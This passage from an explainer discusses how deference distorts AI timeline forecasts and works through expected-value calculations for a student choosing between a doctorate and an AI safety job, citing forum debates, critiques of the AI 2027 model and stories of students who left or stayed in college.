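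The number ten was a guess, but one commenter described a similar case. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When the commenter asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but a listener who counted the dozen opinions as separate judgements would have been far too confident in the claim.

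In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the respondent's own inside view and Ajeya Cotra were the two most common answers, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had written a report known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, came next.

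The two organisers then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in one cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, in another, and Kokotajlo in a third. If a respondent named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, those three therefore counted as fewer than three independent opinions, perhaps 1.5 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

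This fits Clarke's suspicion without proving it. Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical even of forum users. They ranked names but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, and they had to decide for themselves how much checking made a view their own. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to people in the main clusters, which would make the real number of sources smaller.

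Respondents may also have overstated their independence, since having an inside view carries some prestige. One respondent later said they had probably claimed to have an inside view when they actually had confusion, doubts about other people's methods, and strong intuitions that came at least as much from the people around them as from evidence.

Cotra's own views changed too. Around the end of 2024 she wrote in a LessWrong comment that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. She thought they understood the arguments about as deeply as she did and had much more practical experience with the latest AI systems. She still had some evidence of her own, from tests of AI agents she had funded. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years and saw it progressing about twice as fast. But she was getting almost no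 use from such agents herself. She couldn't tell whether that was a warning sign, and mostly relied on her social circle's consensus that it didn't matter much.

A newcomer who deferred to Cotra in 2025 was therefore partly deferring to METR and Redwood, perhaps without knowing it. Cotra was working at METR by March 2026, when she published *i underestimated ai capabilities again* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anyone who counts her and METR as separate sources may now be counting much of the same evidence twice.

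### Deference on what to work on

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks that similar habits have distorted the field's plans. In *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he wrote that people direct most of the resources for reducing extreme risks on the assumption that artificial general intelligence is less than a decade away. He called this consensus "somewhat overconfident" and "somewhat unreal", meaning that fewer people had reached it independently than it seemed. He didn't give a count of those people, and the forecasts of November 2026 rest largely on evidence that came after his essay. But he had a good reason for wanting people to name their sources, because critics can't examine the argument behind a view attributed only to "everyone".

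His main example was his own work on decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose. When people asked him in 2016 why he was studying it, he explained at length how it would help researchers control an AI's values. He now wishes he had first said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because he found it interesting and knew mathematics. He thinks many people followed Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a result the field spent too much effort on technical research and too little on persuading the world not to build such AI. In his view, people could have kept deferring and still avoided this shared mistake if they had said that they were deferring.

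Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, disagreed with this account in the comments. He listed several strategic mistakes by Yudkowsky that had seemed obvious to him at the time, such as believing that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe, and not worrying enough that the attempt would inspire competitors. Dai argued that people planning careers in AI safety could have studied these questions first and learned from Yudkowsky's writings without adopting his strategy.

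Benson-Tilsen replied that each question could take a whole career, especially for someone just starting. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Much of the argument that followed came from a misunderstanding. Dai partly acknowledged this but still thought Yudkowsky was a poor example of unavoidable deference.

Dai's objection shows a limit of labelling. If fifty people openly say that they study decision theory because Yudkowsky does, an outsider can see that the work rests on one opinion, but fifty people are still acting on it, so somebody has to check it. *Dangers of deference*, an earlier post by Benson-Tilsen, explains why this may not happen. People often choose whom to defer to by how many others already do, so someone with an early following can keep gaining more, whether or not they deserve it. The student can't do all the checking on timelines before the spring,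 but she can avoid counting a forecaster's popularity as evidence.

### How to report a forecast

Clarke and Benson-Tilsen recommend similar habits. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) advises people to say where they got an idea, separate their own contribution from what they are passing on, and give the probability they held before adjusting for other people's opinions. Clarke adds that anyone who asks for another person's timeline should also ask how that person reached it, and considers "I honestly don't know who to defer to" a perfectly good answer.

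The student might say, "My own reading suggests 2040. I plan around 2033, mostly because of Kokotajlo and METR, and I haven't checked Kokotajlo's model." A friend who already follows Kokotajlo then knows that only the 2040 estimate is new information. Benson-Tilsen would also want her to say what would make her stop trusting Kokotajlo, so that someone who can't settle the technical argument can still challenge her choice of expert.

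These habits can put people at a disadvantage. A researcher whom Benson-Tilsen had mentored replied that social pressure and funders' preferences push people to defer even when they know they are doing it. People who openly disagree may have to defend their whole argument from scratch, while those who follow the consensus do not. As in the cascade model, one person bears the burden of revealing information that mostly helps others.

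A harder problem is that people can defer without noticing. As a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe she is responding to the reasons when she is mostly trusting the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them.

Filtering can mislead even someone who judges every argument correctly. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments about whether advanced AI will arrive before 2030. Five should each multiply the student's odds by 1.5 and the other five should each divide them by 1.5, so hearing all ten should leave her at 20%. If her friends tell her only the five in favour, she will reach about 65%. She would sincerely call this her inside view because she assessed every argument she heard, but her friends chose which ones she heard. Asking her friends for sources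 won't reveal the missing five arguments. She has to look for those, preferably by asking someone with later timelines, such as Erdil, for the best case against her view.

### Common evidence or mutual influence in November 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines within days of METR's 5 November report, so the student should ask whether they were responding to the same evidence or to one another. For the AI Futures Project, shared evidence is the better explanation, because METR's figures were far above what Lifland and colleagues had predicted. Several of them signed the new forecast, but they work together and relied mainly on one report, so she should not count each signature as a separate confirmation.

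Forecasters who rely on the report could all make the same mistake. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes METR's calculation. METR combined several tests into one score and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress 1.08 to 2.5 times as fast. METR judged that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence, so outside forecasters have to trust that judgment, however carefully they build their own models.

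The forecasters may also have influenced each other. Mowshowitz notes that Christiano gave three days of talks about the situation and recorded an interview with Patel. Either man could have changed the other's forecast, and we can't tell from the dates of their forecasts how much. But Patel also cited AI's progress in mathematics, which is separate evidence, even if both kinds of progress come from the same improvements in AI models. Not everyone agreed, since Mowshowitz and Erdil kept later dates.

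The student could ask each forecaster what they would predict if METR withdrew its estimate. If some would go back to their August dates, she should count their November updates together as one piece of evidence. If Patel would still expect AI to match the best human experts by 2030 because of the mathematics, his forecast gives her additional evidence.

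## Using a forecast to choose a career step

The student now thinks there is about a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2033, roughly when she would finish the doctorate. To choose between the doctorate and the job, she also has to estimate how much good each would do if AI came early and if it came later.

### The break-even probability

A university freshman facing a similar choice published a simple version of this calculation in 2026. It compares starting work on AI safety at once with staying in education to build skills. In the calculation, immediate work is worth 5 units of impact if AI comes early but only 2 if it comes later, because the worker never builds deep foundations. Training is worth nothing if AI comes early and 50 units if it comes later.

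If *p* is the probability that AI comes early, the expected values are:

- Immediate work: 5p + 2(1 − p)
- Training: 0p + 50(1 − p)

At even odds, immediate work has an expected value of 3.5 units and training has 25. The two options are equally good when 53p = 48, so the break-even probability *p* is 48/53, or about 91%. Training is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival below that, even if they think AI will probably come early.

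Most of this result comes from the figure of 50, as the student can see by changing it and leaving the other payoffs alone.

| Value of training if AI comes later | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 91% |

Suppose she values training at 10, so the break-even chance of early arrival is 8/13, or about 62%. If one forecaster puts the chance at 35% and another at 65%, the doctorate is the better choice under the first forecast and the job is better under the second. With training valued at 50, the doctorate was better under both.

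The student would lose much more by wrongly acting on the 65% forecast than by wrongly acting on the 35% forecast. If 35% is right, training is worth 6.5 units and immediate work 3.05, so she loses 3.45 units by choosing immediate work. If 65% is right, immediate work is worth 3.95 and training 3.5, so she loses only 0.45 by choosing training. With these values, a student who can't tell which forecaster to believe should train.

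The freshman invented the payoffs and told readers to substitute their own. Forecasters can't supply them, because they depend on the student's abilities, her supervisor and the job on offer. If she borrows a probability from Kokotajlo, she still has to estimate the four payoffs herself. She might also think 2 is too low for immediate work, since a good junior post would teach her a lot. If the job is worth 5 whenever AI comes, and training is still worth 10 in the later case, the break-even probability drops to 50%, which is her own estimate.

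### When more research on timelines is worth the time

Studying timelines further can improve her choice only if it might move her probability across the break-even point. Suppose she values training at 10 and thinks a closer look is equally likely to leave her at 35% or 65%. At her current estimate of 50%, she would choose the doctorate. After studying the question, she would keep that choice half the time and otherwise switch to the job, gaining 0.45 units. On average the study is worth about 0.23 units, less than 5% of what she expects from the doctorate. That could justify a few weekends of reading, but it would hardly justify a year's delay.

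She might learn more by investigating the doctorate. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 units if AI comes later. Learning which value is correct would be worth 0.5 units on average, more than twice as much as the timeline study. She could start by talking to the supervisor's current students.

Some people in the field think nearly everyone should spend less time on timelines. A policy researcher then working at OpenAI argued that most useful actions, such as improving risk assessment or getting competent people into government, are the same across the plausible range of dates. The researcher and colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance hadn't helped them prepare much. A campaigner for pausing AI development has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, spend months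 looking for something faster, and find something worse. The campaigner thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with.

That is good advice for a campaigner whose demand stays the same whether AI is two years away or ten. It is less useful when the value of the work depends on when it takes effect. One commenter replied to the policy researcher that a technology needing 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value if the median arrival date is 20 years away. A six-year doctorate has the same problem on a smaller scale, so the student has more reason than the campaigner to care about dates, at least while her estimate is close to break-even.

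### Planning for a spread of dates

The freshman's calculation allows only two outcomes, "early" and "later". In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide spread of dates. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain themselves.

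Ord's main example was Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with short timelines. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, beginning with the AI Futures Project's spring update, but the student can still follow Ord in considering the whole distribution.

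Ord applied this when deciding whether to write another book. He thought the book would need about five years to have much effect, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book kept about 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI. He guessed that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after considering them. He thought people might be undervaluing slow projects, including doctorates. By the student's estimate, a doctorate whose benefits come only at the end keeps about half its value, so it would have to be at least twice as valuable as the job before that discount.

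Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had reached a similar figure three years earlier in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a Metaculus forecast to estimate that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. He thought the difference between a doctorate that suits someone and one that doesn't could easily be larger than that. He also objected to treating a doctorate as pure delay, because doctoral students do research. If the student could publish useful safety work in her second year, the value of zero assigned to training in the early case is too low.

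A commenter thought Lawsen had understated the urgency, because AI safety was growing by perhaps 40% a year and one more person would therefore make a larger difference now than later. The commenter added that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't do what ten people could do in ten years. They estimated that a year of work now might be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade later. Lawsen answered that work close to the arrival of advanced AI has advantages too, because people will have a better idea of what the systems look like.

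An AI safety researcher raised a related objection to Ord's essay, accepting the case for broad timelines but arguing that most people should still focus on short ones. The researcher's reasons were that fewer people are preparing for early arrival, the danger is greater if it happens, and work can be aimed more precisely at a world that still looks like today's. The researcher also expected this work to stay useful if AI came later, while work designed for a distant date would be less useful if AI came soon. In the freshman's calculation, this argument raises the value of immediate work if AI comes early. Raising that value from 5 to 50 would lower break-even from 91% to 49%.

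Another commenter doubted that acting on short timelines does little harm if they prove wrong, since AI companies also use the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon to justify pushing ahead. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but wanted the field as a whole to balance it with work aimed at longer timelines.

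Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much a person can achieve if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, provided AI doesn't take over, the future is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because money takes time to spend well. These are rough estimates in a research note, and the conclusion for experienced researchers doesn't carry over to a student who hasn't started yet.

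Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also distinguished students from established professionals on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. He described three scenarios: AI automates AI research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress stalls, perhaps for decades. He said that someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so young people should usually plan for the middle scenario. Established professionals have less to gain by waiting and can concentrate on the first scenario. Todd's rule of thumb was to plan for a date slightly later than the shortest scenario.

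His comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training. Without the doctorate, the student would spend those six years working, so she should compare herself as a new PhD with herself as a researcher with six years of job experience. That gap is probably much smaller than tenfold.

### Life decisions based on *AI 2027*

By the middle of 2025, some people were already making large decisions because of one forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario. A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) checked the equations and code behind it and argued, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that the models were far too weak to support such decisions.

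One problem was that the forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity in under four years from any starting point. The curve described the length of software task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The length started at 15 minutes and first doubled after 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together took 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 45 months. When a reader replaced 15 minutes with 15 *nanoseconds*, the full model still gave a median of 2035 for an AI that could outperform human programmers. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted the past data, with dates ranging from less than a year away to never.

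Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes. He still considered the model the "least bad" one available and thought early arrival was a serious possibility. In the comments, Ben West asked which better model people should use for their decisions. Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide range of models and giving this one very little weight. Another commenter, JWS, said people don't need a formal model, since they can also rely on common sense or the best explanation they have.

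A writer on AI governance gave titotal a broader reply, arguing that people who ignore the forecast are still betting on something, often the unstated assumption that they should stay in their present job. The writer thought it reasonable to save less for a few years, put off having children or leave a computer science degree for a job in AI safety, because people could recover from these choices if AI came late, while being unprepared if it came early might be much worse. But some of these choices are harder to undo than the writer suggests, since putting off children for a few years can mean not having them.

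titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that could "blow up in your face". Lifland basically agreed, but pointed out that nobody can find such plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. The governance writer doubted that good ones always exist. Someone expecting AI within a few years might go into state-level policy immediately, while someone expecting it in 30 years might build expertise at a federal institution, and a compromise could be poor in both cases.

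In January 2026, titotal judged that METR's simpler trend, with a constant doubling time, had held up better than the *AI 2027* curve. By April, however, the AI Futures Project was shortening its timelines again, so a student who had based a career choice on one of those curves in January would soon have had to reconsider it.

### People who left and people who stayed

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return. Unlike her, many students who think of leaving do not have a job in the field.

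*College life with short AGI timelines* is by a Harvard graduate who stayed in college, partly because, as an international student, they needed the degree to remain in the United States. Their median for AGI fell from 20 years away in the first year of college to three in the last, then rose to five. In response, they designed a special major with few time-consuming requirements, which freed hundreds of hours for safety research. Skipping the harder statistics courses turned out to be a mistake, because the graduate needed them for later work.

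The graduate counted about ten students in Boston who, over three years, had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI. When friends asked whether they should do the same, the graduate would reply, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time safety job was a good answer, but was more hesitant if friends only planned to study alone and look for work, since they could apply for jobs while enrolled without leaving a gap in their CVs.

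Another person who left college for AI safety later warned that a bachelor's degree matters more than people might expect, because even organisations that know a candidate's work may worry about looking unserious if they hire someone without one. This person admitted to drawing on only a few experiences. A reply to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* also discourages nearly everyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative, and suggests that degrees could become more valuable as AI makes it harder to tell applicants apart by their work.

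An undergraduate wrote *Arguments for and against me dropping out* in 2026, before deciding whether to leave. A belief in short timelines was one of the main reasons to go, but the student called it "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to examine it first. The student also saw that staying didn't have to mean full-time study. Effort on coursework had already fallen from about 65% of the maximum to 40%, and taking a single class would lower it to 15%. That makes the choice less drastic, although a student can't expect to learn as much from a degree at 15% effort.

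These are a few stories, mostly from people at selective American universities, and nobody knows how the same people would have done had they chosen differently. Most of the stories also concern first degrees. The student with two offers is about to finish hers, so she can take the job without giving up the degree.

### Choosing steps that can be undone

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who started a doctorate in AI safety in Germany and then quit, warns that a doctorate can commit a person for three to seven years, but recommends treating it as a trial. Before starting, the writer had promised to reconsider at a set point and leave if it wasn't working. By then the writer was unhappy and no longer believed the research would matter, and the promise made it easier to leave. A commenter defended doctorates as the easiest source of research funding for people who don't yet have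 one.

In a comment under his own post, Lawsen noted that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to get into one. But he also saw a reason to act as if timelines were short, since people can adjust if AI takes longer than they expected but have no time to switch if it arrives suddenly.

The student can include these possibilities in her calculation. Suppose leaving the doctorate at the first clear warning would still give her 4 of the 5 units available if AI comes early, and taking the job but returning for a doctorate would give her 8 of the 10 units available if AI comes later.

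| Plan | If AI comes early | If AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Job, with no way back to a doctorate | 5 | 2 |
| Job, then a doctorate if AI is late | 5 | 8 |
| Doctorate, finished whatever happens | 0 | 10 |
| Doctorate, left at the first clear warning | 4 | 10 |

Even with her forecast unchanged at 50%, her best choice depends on which step she can undo. If she can undo only the doctorate, the break-even probability rises from 62% to 89%, and she should almost certainly start the doctorate. If she can undo only the job, it falls to 29%, and she should take the job.

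If she can undo either choice, the break-even probability is 67%, but the decision matters much less. By choosing wrongly, she would lose at most 2 units if AI came late and 1 if it came early, whereas she could lose 8 and 5 if she had no way to switch.

The 4 units for leaving the doctorate depend on her getting a warning early enough to find useful work. If she thinks she has only an even chance of that, she should replace the 4 with a 2, which lowers the 89% to 73%. Before the spring, she can ask the university whether it would hold her place for a year, and the safety organisation whether it would consider her again if she left the doctorate early.
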